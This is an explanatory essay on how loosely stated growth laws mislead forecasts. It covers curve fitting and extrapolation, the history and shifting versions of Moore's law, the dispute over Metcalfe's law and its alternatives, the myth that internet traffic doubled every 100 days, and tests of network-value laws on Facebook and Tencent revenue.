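# How loosely stated growth laws distort forecasts of AI progress and impact

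## What a growth law states and how to question one

A growth law is a short rule for how a quantity rises with time or with another quantity. The best-known example is Moore's law, which usually states that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every two years. Other growth laws relate a network's value to its number of users, or the length of task an AI system can finish to its release date. Forecasters use growth laws because a single number, such as a doubling time, lets them extrapolate from a handful of past measurements to any future year.

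People tend to repeat a growth law in a single sentence that often leaves out what the original measurements counted, which years they covered and what had to stay true for the growth to continue. A forecaster who finds a law weakly supported can discount it by widening the forecast or making it conditional. Discounting a law doesn't mean assuming slower progress, since a weakly supported law can overestimate or underestimate growth.

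### Five types of curve

Every growth law assumes a functional form, meaning a type of curve. Most laws in use take one of the five forms in the table, where t is time, x is some other quantity, and the remaining letters are constants.

| Form | Formula | Example | Axes on which it looks straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | a = 10, b = 10: 10, 20, 30, 40 | Ordinary axes |
| Power law | y = c·x^k | c = 1, k = 2: x of 10, 20, 40 gives 100, 400, 1,600 | Both axes logarithmic |
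| Exponential | y = y₀·2^(t/D) | y₀ = 10, D = 1: 10, 20, 40, 80 | Only the vertical axis logarithmic |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(T − t) | C = 80, T = 8: 10 at t = 0, 20 at t = 4, 40 at t = 6, 80 at t = 7 | None of these; it bends upward on all of them |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + A·e^(−kt)) | L = 100, A = 9, k = 0.693: 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78 | None of these, though its early part is nearly straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic |

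On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of that line is the exponent k. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^k. Under Metcalfe's law, for example, the value of a network grows with an exponent of 2, so doubling the users quadruples the value.

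In exponential growth, the doubling time D is constant. A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows 41% a year doubles in two. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The example in the table takes four units of time to double, then two, then one, and it reaches infinity at t = 8. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic law must fail before the time at which it predicts infinity.

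The logistic curve is S-shaped. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its rate of growth as k·(1 − y/L)·y, where y is the quantity that is growing, L is its ceiling and k is a constant. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. That term shrinks as y rises. Growth is fastest at the turning point, where y is half of L, and then slows toward zero.

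### Why curves agree on the past and then part

Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes as close as possible to the data. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A score of 1 means that every point lies on the curve, and 0 means that the curve does no better than a flat line at the average. MathWorks' *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* (2024) warns that R² measures only this closeness, so a high score does not justify extrapolating the curve or preferring one model to another.

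For example, suppose six yearly measurements are 10, 20, 41, 79, 158 and 300. The table compares an exponential fitted to them with a logistic whose ceiling is set at 3,000.

| Year | Data | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 41 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 79 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 158 | 155.6 | 157.1 |
| 5 | 300 | 307.7 | 300.7 |
| 10 | none | about 9,300 | about 2,360 |
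| 15 | none | about 281,000 | about 2,980 |

R², computed on the logarithms of the data, is 0.9997 for the exponential and 0.9999 for the logistic. The exponential is four times as high as the logistic five years after the last measurement, and more than ninety times as high after ten years. The six points are also consistent with ceilings other than 3,000. Logistic curves with ceilings of 1,500 and 10,000 also pass within 4% of every point, and they give about 1,350 and 4,950 for year 10.

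Sandberg and colleagues explain that more careful fitting cannot fix this, because early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. They construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements below that level would leave the ceiling unknown.

The logistic is not necessarily the safe choice. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues likewise find that such fits tend to put the turning point close to the present. Their example is world oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert put the global peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has risen. AI data raise the same difficulty. In *Are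 AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 to data on task lengths, but an exponential fits the same data with an R² of 0.98.

Two checks are more useful than R². One is to look at the errors left after fitting the curve. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part* advises plotting them, because a systematic pattern suggests that the form could be better. In the invented series, the exponential runs above the data at both ends and below it in the middle. A hidden bend would produce this pattern, but with six points and errors this small, chance could too.

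The other check uses held-out data, which is kept back from the fit. An exponential fitted to only the first four points predicts roughly 160 and 320 for the last two, and the measured values were 158 and 300. The second miss could be noise or the start of a slowdown. The forecasting textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* recommends a test period at least as long as the furthest forecast, and by that standard two held-out years are a weak test of a forecast for year 10. Repeated use also weakens the test. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* points out that someone who tries many models and keeps whichever does best on the held-out period may have overfitted that period as well.

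Held-out tests can expose a law that predicts poorly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used six proposed laws to predict the unit costs of 62 technologies, basing each forecast only on data up to a chosen year. One law, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

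Power laws have had the most thorough audit of this kind, although it concerns distributions (how often large values occur), not growth over time. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) re-examined 24 datasets that other researchers had thought followed a power law. They firmly ruled it out for seven and found it convincing, with no serious rival, for only one, the frequency of words in English text. They conclude that a straight line on logarithmic axes is necessary for a power law but far from sufficient. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives an example from political blogs, where the plotted points visibly curve but a straight-line fit still has an R² of 0.898.

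### Six questions

Since a good fit settles so little, a growth law needs questioning on other grounds too.

1. What exactly is the measured quantity, and is it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing that matters?
2. Do rival curves fit as well?
3. Does the result survive another time window or another dataset?
4. Is there a mechanism, and what must continue for it to hold?
5. How far beyond the data does the forecast reach?
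6. What conversion steps lie between the trend and the conclusion? A conversion step is an assumption that turns a trend in one quantity into a forecast of another, such as from transistors to computing speed.

### Moore's law as a worked case

The original statement of Moore's law, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), is narrower than most people who cite it realise. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects begin to ruin too many chips. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, which was about 50 in 1965. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, observed that this number had doubled roughly every year. He expected the rate to hold for at least ten more years, and so predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

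*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi points out that Moore also changed the quantity, from components on the cheapest chips to components on the most complex ones. The popular version, in which computer performance doubles every 18 months, came from neither text. Tuomi traces it to an Intel colleague who combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. "I never said 18 months," Moore told W. Wayt Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview for *Scientific American*.

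Measured rates also differ. In a history of the law, Mollick (2006) found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 2015, TechCentral quoted Intel's then chief executive, Brian Krzanich, as saying the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two. Over 20 years, doubling every two years produces four times as much growth as doubling every two and a half, about 1,000-fold compared with 256-fold.

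| Version | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore in 1965, cheapest chips | 12 months | about 1,050,000-fold |
| Popular version, performance | 18 months | about 10,300-fold |
| Moore in 1975, most complex chips | 24 months | about 1,020-fold |
| Mollick, memory-chip density | 26 months | about 600-fold |
| Krzanich, Intel's later pace | 30 months | about 260-fold |

The popular version of Moore's law has transistor counts doubling every 18 months, and the 1975 version every two years. That difference changes a forecast for 2000 by more than a factor of ten. Tuomi projected both rates forward from Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000. The 18-month rule overshoots that count by about 1.4 billion, and the two-year rule by about 10 million.

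**The measured quantity.** Whether Moore's 1965 forecast came true depends on which chips one counts. Mollick calls it quite accurate. Tuomi objects that no chip with 65,000 components existed in 1975, when Intel's new memory chips held 16,384 bits. Such a chip has around 32,000 components, counting both transistors and capacitors, so judged by the most complex chip, the forecast was very good, off by one doubling in ten. But the 1965 article was about the cheapest chips, and Tuomi notes that, based on sales volumes, the 16,384-bit chip would have reached its lowest cost only around 1983.

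The choice of chips also affected how smooth the curve looked. Moore later explained that his 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. According to Mollick, Intel's other co-founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in 1977 under a more general label, so readers saw an unbroken trend in chips as a whole.

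Nagy and colleagues tested a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, against Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were hard to tell apart because they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production rises as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. For example, if cost halves every two years while cumulative production doubles every year, each doubling of production goes with a 29% fall in cost, and both laws fit the record perfectly. Their forecasts differ only if production stops growing at a constant exponential rate. If its growth slows, cost keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law.

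**Other windows and datasets.** Tuomi fitted separate trends to Intel's microprocessors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months in the period after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium families. Over 20 years, those rates would give growth of roughly 1,900-fold, 155-fold and 22-fold. However, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a held-out test that Moore's law passed. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their prediction intervals. The two findings are compatible because a trend can hold on average for half a century and still mislead anyone who takes its rate from a single decade. The four-year test also covers only about two doublings.

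Moore's 1975 paper is a good example of how to question one's own law by examining its mechanism. Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had raised density about 32 times, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness." Chip size and line width could keep improving, but cleverness could add perhaps one more factor of four because designers had nearly run out of wasted space on the chip, so the doubling time had to lengthen.

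Moore's reasoning was sound, but one of its premises failed. He expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the last gains from cleverness over several years. Mollick recounts that the device proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore was right about the two-year rate, but chips had fewer components than he forecast.

Later, people's belief in the law became a second mechanism sustaining it. Moore told Gibbs that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort to do so. In 1997 that effort cost Intel about $2.5 billion in research and development, up from $1.9 billion the year before. The trend therefore depended on spending that had to keep growing.

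**Reach.** Moore had about six years of data in 1965 and forecast ten years ahead, which he called "a pretty long extrapolation" in the Gibbs interview. He also gave the forecast an end date, which later versions dropped. Nagy and colleagues show how quickly uncertainty grows. From solar-power costs for 1977 to 2009, their exponential projection gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12. For 2030 it gave 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and almost 28 times the bottom for 2030.

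**Conversion steps.** Tuomi lists three extensions of the law beyond component counts, first to the processing power of a chip, then to the computing power of whole systems, then to the price of computing power. The first assumes that extra transistors turn into speed, the second that the other hardware and the software keep up with the processor, and the third that sellers pass the gains on to buyers. The first assumption can fail on its own. In 1998 Intel sold a 300 MHz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a second version, the 300A, with 19 million transistors and the same clock speed. The extra transistors were memory built into the chip. Memory can speed up a processor, but a 2.5-fold rise in transistor count does not establish that performance rose nearly as much.

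## How Metcalfe's law became a rule for valuing networks

Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows as the square of its number of users, began as a sales pitch for hardware. Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, a technology for linking nearby computers, and founded 3Com to sell it. He says in *Increasing Returns*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that the idea came to him after he repeatedly failed to get small networks to work. Metcalfe (2006) recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that he made a slide around 1980 to persuade early customers to try bigger networks.

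The slide compared a network's cost, which grows in proportion to the number of users, with its number of connections, which grows as the square of the number of users. If each user costs C to connect, N users cost C·N. If each connection is worth A, the network is worth about A·N². The two are equal when N = C/A, which Metcalfe calls the critical mass, and a larger network is worth more than it costs. 3Com sold its first Ethernet card for $5,000 in 1980, and the price had fallen to $1,000 by 1982. If A were $100 (an invented figure), that drop would have cut the critical mass from 50 users to 10.

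The sales argument concerns only networks near the crossing point. It doesn't depend on what a network of ten million users is worth. Metcalfe writes that the law applies mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass.

The writer George Gilder named the law in *Forbes* in September 1993. In *Metcalf's Law and Legacy*, he wrote that connecting any number n of machines, "whether computers, phones or even cars", yields n squared in potential value. This version leaves out costs and critical mass, and Gilder applied it to tens of millions of computers. He also called the effect "exponential", although exponential growth is much faster than quadratic growth. The investor who hosted Metcalfe's 2006 essay on his blog made the same mistake, and a reader corrected him.

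By the late 1990s people were citing the law as a reason to invest. If a network's value grows with the square of its number of users while its costs grow linearly, a company can lose money now and expect growth to make up for it. Kling (1999), in *The Last Inch and Metcalfe's Law*, complained that "blind faith" in the law was leading investors to put billions of dollars into companies whose only near-term aim was to attract users. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), a summary from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the law as an article of faith among entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and engineers. Metcalfe heard Vice President Al Gore cite the law in a speech at MIT, and later wrote, "I helped Gore inflate the Internet Bubble by touting Metcalfe's Law."

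It is harder to show that anyone used the formula to price a company. Brad Templeton, who refereed a critique of the law for *IEEE Spectrum*, objected that investors had mostly valued dot-com companies on linear measures, such as page views or multiples of revenue. In *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, he asked the critics for one network that somebody had valued by the square of its membership, and found none in their draft. The law may have encouraged companies to chase growth even if investors never used it to set a share price.

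### Four laws and how to derive them

Metcalfe's law has three well-known alternatives. Each is based on the assumption that the value of a network of n users is proportional to a count of something in the network.

**Sarnoff's law**, named after the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff, is that the value of a broadcast network is proportional to its number of viewers, n. Each viewer gets the programme but gains nothing from the other viewers.

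Metcalfe's law bases a network's value on the number of possible links between its users. Each of n users can connect to n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links, or about n²/2 for large n. Using this count to measure value assumes that all links are worth the same.

**Reed's law** counts the possible groups among n users. The computer scientist David Reed had mailing lists, chat rooms and auction communities in mind. Each user is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Leaving out the empty group and the n groups with a single member gives 2ⁿ − n − 1. Reed (1999) argues in *That Sneaky Exponential* that the exponential term must eventually exceed any linear or squared term, even if groups contribute very little value at first.

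However, in a network of 30 people, each person belongs to more than 500 million possible groups, and nobody could take part in more than a tiny fraction of them. Reed recognises that users' money and attention grow only in proportion to n, so the total they pay cannot keep up with the number of groups. This limit matters to investors because a company's revenue depends on what users pay rather than on how many groups they could form.

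The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed the **Odlyzko–Tilly law**, which ranks links by value, in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005). They developed the case with Bob Briscoe in a July 2006 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, and *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) reprints its main passages. The derivation uses Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that the second item in a ranking is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on. If the values of a user's contacts follow this pattern, the network is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) to that user. This sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of n, so the total value for all n users is about n log n.

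The table shows how each law's count changes when the number of users doubles. The counts are in different units, so only their growth factors are comparable.

| Law | Quantity counted | 10 users | 20 users | Growth from 10 to 20 users | Growth from 1 million to 2 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | Users | 10 | 20 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Odlyzko–Tilly | Links weighted by rank | 28 | 71 | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
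| Metcalfe | Possible links | 45 | 190 | 4.2-fold | 4-fold |
| Reed | Possible groups | 1,013 | 1,048,555 | about 1,035-fold | a number with over 300,000 digits |

The gap between Metcalfe's law and the Odlyzko–Tilly law widens greatly over longer ranges. When a network grows from a thousand users to a million, its value rises a million-fold under Metcalfe's law but about 1,900-fold under the Odlyzko–Tilly law, less than twice the thousand-fold rise under Sarnoff's law.

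The correction was soon restated loosely too. Converge Digest (2006), a telecoms news site, reported that the critics argued networks grow "logarithmically". Logarithmic growth is slower than Sarnoff's law, whereas the critics' n log n is faster.

### The dispute over the square

The critics' basic objection is that links are not equally valuable. In a network the size of the internet, people never use most possible links. Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge that the point is old and that Metcalfe had made it himself.

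A network's value can still grow with the square of its users when some links are worth more than others, because growth also depends on who joins. Suppose that the values of a user's possible contacts follow Zipf's law across a fixed population of 1,000 people, and that people join the network at random. When 10% have joined, each user can expect to reach 10% of the total value of their possible contacts. When 20% have joined, each can expect to reach 20%. The number of users and the value each one gets have both doubled, so total value has quadrupled, as in Metcalfe's law. The n log n result requires that each user's most valuable contacts are already on the network, so that newcomers add less and less value.

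A reader's comment on Templeton's *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* (2006) recounts an older argument that a network's value grows as the square of its number of subscribers. The commenter heard it from an MIT professor named Staelin, who was discussing the business case for a satellite network. Unlike Gilder's version of the law, Staelin's defined value, as the number of subscribers multiplied by the chance that a subscriber could reach a given organisation. With S subscribers out of M potential ones, that is S·(S/M), which grows as S². The argument assumes that people join at random, but others promptly pointed out that relationships cluster and that people tend to join the networks their contacts already use.

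The critics also argued from the behaviour of companies. Under Metcalfe's law, joining two networks of sizes m and n creates extra value proportional to 2mn, so all network operators should want to interconnect. Kling had set out a version of this argument in 1999, crediting the economist Hal Varian. If one network has 36 members and another has 64, and the value to each member equals the number of people on the network, connecting them raises the value of the small network from 1,296 to 3,600 and that of the large one from 4,096 to 6,400, a gain of 2,304 for each. But Briscoe and colleagues observe that many operators resisted interconnection for a long time, and that larger ones usually demand payment from smaller ones.

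With n log n, the same merger gives the small network a larger gain than the large one, about 37 compared with 29. The total rises by 17%, compared with 85% under the square, so both networks have less reason to connect. This makes n log n a better fit for how the networks behave.

This argument has a serious gap, because a gain for a network's members is not necessarily a gain for its owner. Before the merger, the large network can offer a new customer 64 contacts against its rival's 36. Afterwards both offer 100, and the large network has lost its main selling point. Its owner may therefore refuse to connect, or demand payment, even if value grows as the square of the number of members. Both sides also gain under the n log n law, so it cannot explain an outright refusal without some further cause such as competition. Companies' behavior is therefore weak evidence about which formula is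 right.

Metcalfe replied to the critics in August 2006. He conceded that he had never tested his law numerically, but pointed out that they had not tested theirs either. He challenged them to test it with real network sizes and values. He also suggested that A, which he now called "affinity", might change with the network's size and start to fall beyond some point.

That suggestion is reasonable, but it means the law can't predict how value grows until someone specifies how A changes with N. If A stays constant, value grows as N². If A falls as 1/N, value grows linearly, and if it falls as (log N)/N, the result is the Odlyzko–Tilly law.

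Templeton thought both sides were too optimistic about some networks. In mailing lists and discussion groups, spam and quarrels increase with membership. Even good messages become a burden, since nobody can read 500 well-argued opinions on one topic. A network's value may therefore peak and then decline as it grows, though moderators and filters can delay the decline. Templeton doubted that any single law covers every kind of network. Kling had made a similar point by subtracting a cost that grows as n³ from a value that grows as n², so the network has a finite best size.

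Each law follows from its assumptions, and the dispute was about those assumptions, so theory alone could not settle it. Researchers later tried to test the laws on company data, and *Metcalfe's Law*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, holds that the data favour Metcalfe's law.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

During the same boom, officials and executives repeated a growth law that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post about the claim, quotes it from a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce, whose officials then used it repeatedly in speeches. The report's footnote cites a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power.

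In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's claim by another route. The department had cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. UUNET was part of the telecoms company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNET's network was doubling every four months. At the end of that year, he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. According to Odlyzko, for most of 1997 to 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were talking about the capacity of UUNET's network, but the popular version of the claim was about traffic on the whole internet.

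Sidgmore's figures should have made people suspicious even if they were read as claims about UUNET alone. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) estimated from what public data they could find that internet traffic was growing about 100% a year. They also noticed that Sidgmore had said internet revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Both claims could be true only if prices had dropped by a factor of about five, which they had not.

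The fast growth had been real for a while. Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* estimates that US backbone traffic (traffic on the internet's main long-distance links) rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days. The table compares his later estimates with a projection that starts from the 1996 figure and doubles every 100 days.

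| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Projection with doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | about 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | about 470 million |

By 2001 the projection was roughly 7,000 to 12,000 times too high. Anyone could have caught the error with some arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Divided among a generous 500 million users, that traffic would have come to about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, around the clock. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

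The lower estimates also have weaknesses. Most internet providers did not publish their traffic, and Odlyzko describes much of his evidence as circumstantial. His "doubling each year" covers anything from 70% to 150% growth. The consulting firm RHK gave a higher estimate of about 200% a year, and Caslon, an online guide to networks, reports that an analyst named Roberts claimed traffic had quadrupled in a year by the first half of 2001. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf thought 80% to 100% more likely. Even Roberts's figure is only a third of the growth implied by the 100-day claim.

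Many engineers knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of the replies, people who had joined the industry late or worked at small providers often took the claim seriously because their own traffic had sometimes grown very rapidly. Veterans at large networks could see that it was wrong but kept quiet in public, some because they did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others because the claim was useful when they asked for bigger budgets.

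At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko, who worked in AT&T's research labs, persuaded the division's managers at a meeting that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so this meant the company was gaining market share, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed.

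Executives used the claim to argue for more investment. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that high growth, and a popular belief in even higher growth, led to a surge of investment. In their account, the crash of 2000 came when investors realised that capacity far exceeded demand.

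It is much less clear how much of the overinvestment the claim caused. Odlyzko wrote during the boom that it "surely" helped inflate the price of optical networking stocks, but only that it "may" have helped inflate technology stocks in general. In the abstract of *Internet Traffic Growth*, his 2003 paper, he states without hedging that myths about traffic inflated the bubble. Neither text separates the claim's effect from the effects of cheap capital, competition between carriers or the real doubling of traffic each year. The veterans' replies also suggest that some people repeated the claim to justify spending they already wanted.

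Better equipment also added to the spare capacity. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold, while demand across all long-distance networks grew about fourfold. Over the same years, better equipment raised the amount of data each fibre could carry about a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold and outgrown even that capacity.

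## What the data on network value show

When Metcalfe answered his critics in 2006, neither side had tested its formula against real networks. Later tests all used a proxy for value, because nobody can directly observe what a network is worth to the people on it. Researchers have used the share of firms that do some task online, a company's yearly revenue, its stock-market value and the price of Bitcoin. In most of these tests, value rose faster than the number of users. Estimates of how much faster vary, and even for the same company they can change within a few years.

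### Internet use in Europe

In *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law* (2013), Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues presented what they believed was the first such validation. An earlier version of the test is a chapter of Madureira's doctoral thesis, *Value of digital information networks* (2011). The data came from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and covered more than 30 countries between 2002 and 2009.

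Madureira measured network size as the share of households or firms with internet access, and approximated value by the share that used the internet for a particular purpose, such as ordering goods, training, or looking things up with a search engine. For each of nine such measures, Madureira fitted one curve proportional to n² and another proportional to n log n, the law that Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly proposed.

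In the thesis, the n² curve fit seven measures more closely than n log n did, but n log n fit better for search engines and training. Search use followed a nearly straight line because almost every firm with a connection used search engines. The share of firms that search cannot exceed the share that are online, so growth along a squared curve has to end at some point. Madureira assumed that search use had followed a squared curve in smaller networks, but the data included no networks that small.

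The test also could hardly distinguish n log n from a straight line, so it effectively compared roughly proportional growth with squared growth. Madureira counted users as fractions of 2.2 billion internet addresses, and for numbers that large, n log n is almost a straight line. When access doubles from 40% to 80%, n log n rises 2.07-fold, while a straight line rises 2-fold and a square rises 4-fold.

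Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's law*, found four flaws in the tests published up to then:

- A test has to identify which kind of network effect is at work and in which market.
- Data from several markets usually call for scaled network sizes. Five million users would be most of Finland but a small part of Germany.
- The quality of a network can change over time, and a test may need to control for that.
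- Researchers should not mix individual and aggregate measures. If a network's total value grows as n², its value per user grows only as n, so figures for the typical user can't be compared with n².

After correcting for these problems, Van Hove reanalysed the Eurostat results and found that n² fitted better than n log n. This supports the law, because the correction could have favoured either formula. But the share of firms that order goods online is still a weak proxy for network value, because it measures how common a habit is. Online shops also improved during the years in which more firms got connected, and that alone could have raised the share of connected firms that used them.

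### Facebook and Tencent

In 2013 Metcalfe took up his own challenge by comparing Facebook's annual revenue from 2004 to 2013 with its monthly active users. He used a slider to adjust an n² curve by eye until it matched. In 2015 the computer scientists Zhang, Liu and Xu used a statistical fit instead and added data from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They compared four laws (n, n log n, n² and 2ⁿ) and found that n² fitted best.

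The candidate laws left a large gap between n² and 2ⁿ. With a billion users, 2ⁿ has about 300 million digits, so it could never have fitted any company's revenue. That made n² the fastest-growing candidate that could have fitted the data, and nobody had tried a steeper power such as n³.

*Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) added n³ and n⁴ to the laws tested and extended the data to 2020 for Facebook and 2019 for Tencent. It also refitted every law to shorter periods. The table gives the typical error of each fit as a percentage of the range of the revenue data, with the lowest error for each company and period in bold.

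| Data up to | Facebook n² | Facebook n³ | Facebook n⁴ | Tencent n² | Tencent n³ | Tencent n⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | **4.36** | 8.86 | 11.77 | **2.35** | 7.34 | 12.34 |
| 2013 | **2.68** | 6.45 | 10.31 | **1.21** | 7.56 | 12.69 |
| 2014 | 5.10 | **3.96** | 6.61 | **0.91** | 7.08 | 11.85 |
| 2016 | 5.44 | **1.87** | 6.06 | **1.84** | 8.04 | 12.75 |
| 2017 | 5.52 | **1.41** | 5.81 | 8.52 | **8.06** | 9.27 |
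| 2019 | 6.48 | **1.14** | 4.06 | 10.91 | 8.48 | **7.73** |
| 2020 | 5.65 | **2.55** | 6.79 | – | – | – |

Metcalfe's result was correct for the years he had. Even when n³ is also tested, n² fits Facebook best up to 2013, but with one more year of data a different law fits best. For Tencent, the best-fitting exponent rises from 2 to 3 in 2017 and to 4 in 2019. By then, even the best-fitting law has an error of 7.73%, compared with 0.91% for n² in 2014.

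The results also depend on which revenue is counted. When Zhang and Xu left out income that had little to do with Tencent's social networks, such as payments and online shopping, n² remained the best fit until 2017, and n³ fit best over the full period. They also fitted two smaller networks over short rolling windows. For LinkedIn, n log n fit best in the earlier windows and n² in the later ones. For Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, n log n fit best in one window and n² in the rest.

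Zhang and Xu's coefficients also allow a held-out test. The table below shows the revenue that each law, fitted to Facebook's data up to 2013, predicts for the company's 2.80 billion users in 2020. Actual revenue that year was $86 billion.

| Law | Error up to 2013 | Revenue it gives for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 9.56% | $14 billion |
| n log n | 9.00% | about $22 billion |
| n² | 2.68% | $39 billion |
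| n³ | 6.45% | $98 billion |
| n⁴ | 10.31% | $232 billion |

The law that best fitted the past data predicted less than half of the actual revenue. The n³ law came within 14% of the actual figure, but a forecaster in 2013 would have had no reason to choose it, since its error on the past data was more than twice that of the best-fitting law.

A real forecast would also have had to predict the number of users in 2020. Metcalfe modelled user growth with a logistic curve he called the netoid, and the later studies did the same. The 2015 study's curve for Facebook levelled off at 1.45 billion users. With data to 2020, Zhang and Xu raised that ceiling to 3.03 billion and moved the year of fastest growth from 2010 to 2014. The same update lowered Tencent's ceiling from 2.61 billion to 2.18 billion. The first Facebook ceiling, combined with the n² law fitted up to 2013, would have put the company's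 maximum revenue at about $11 billion a year, an eighth of its revenue in 2020.

*Networks Revenues and Enterprise Value Metcalfe's Law Revisited*, a study of Facebook and Netflix, proposes measuring Facebook's size as a share of all internet users, which makes the ceiling clear because a share cannot exceed 100%. But the forecaster then has to predict the number of internet users instead.

### How revenue per user produces an exponent

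Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users grew from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion and its revenue from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. If revenue is proportional to a power of n, the exponent k has to satisfy

k = ln(revenue growth) / ln(user growth) = ln(10.92) / ln(2.28) = 2.391 / 0.823 ≈ 2.9.

Revenue is the number of users multiplied by revenue per user, so the logarithm of its growth is the sum of a part from user growth and a part from growth in revenue per user. The apparently strong support for the cube law combines the two.

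| | 2013 | 2020 | Growth | Logarithm of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.23 billion | 2.80 billion | 2.28-fold | 0.823 |
| Revenue per user | $6.40 | $30.70 | 4.80-fold | 1.568 |
| Revenue | $7.87 billion | $85.97 billion | 10.92-fold | 2.391 |

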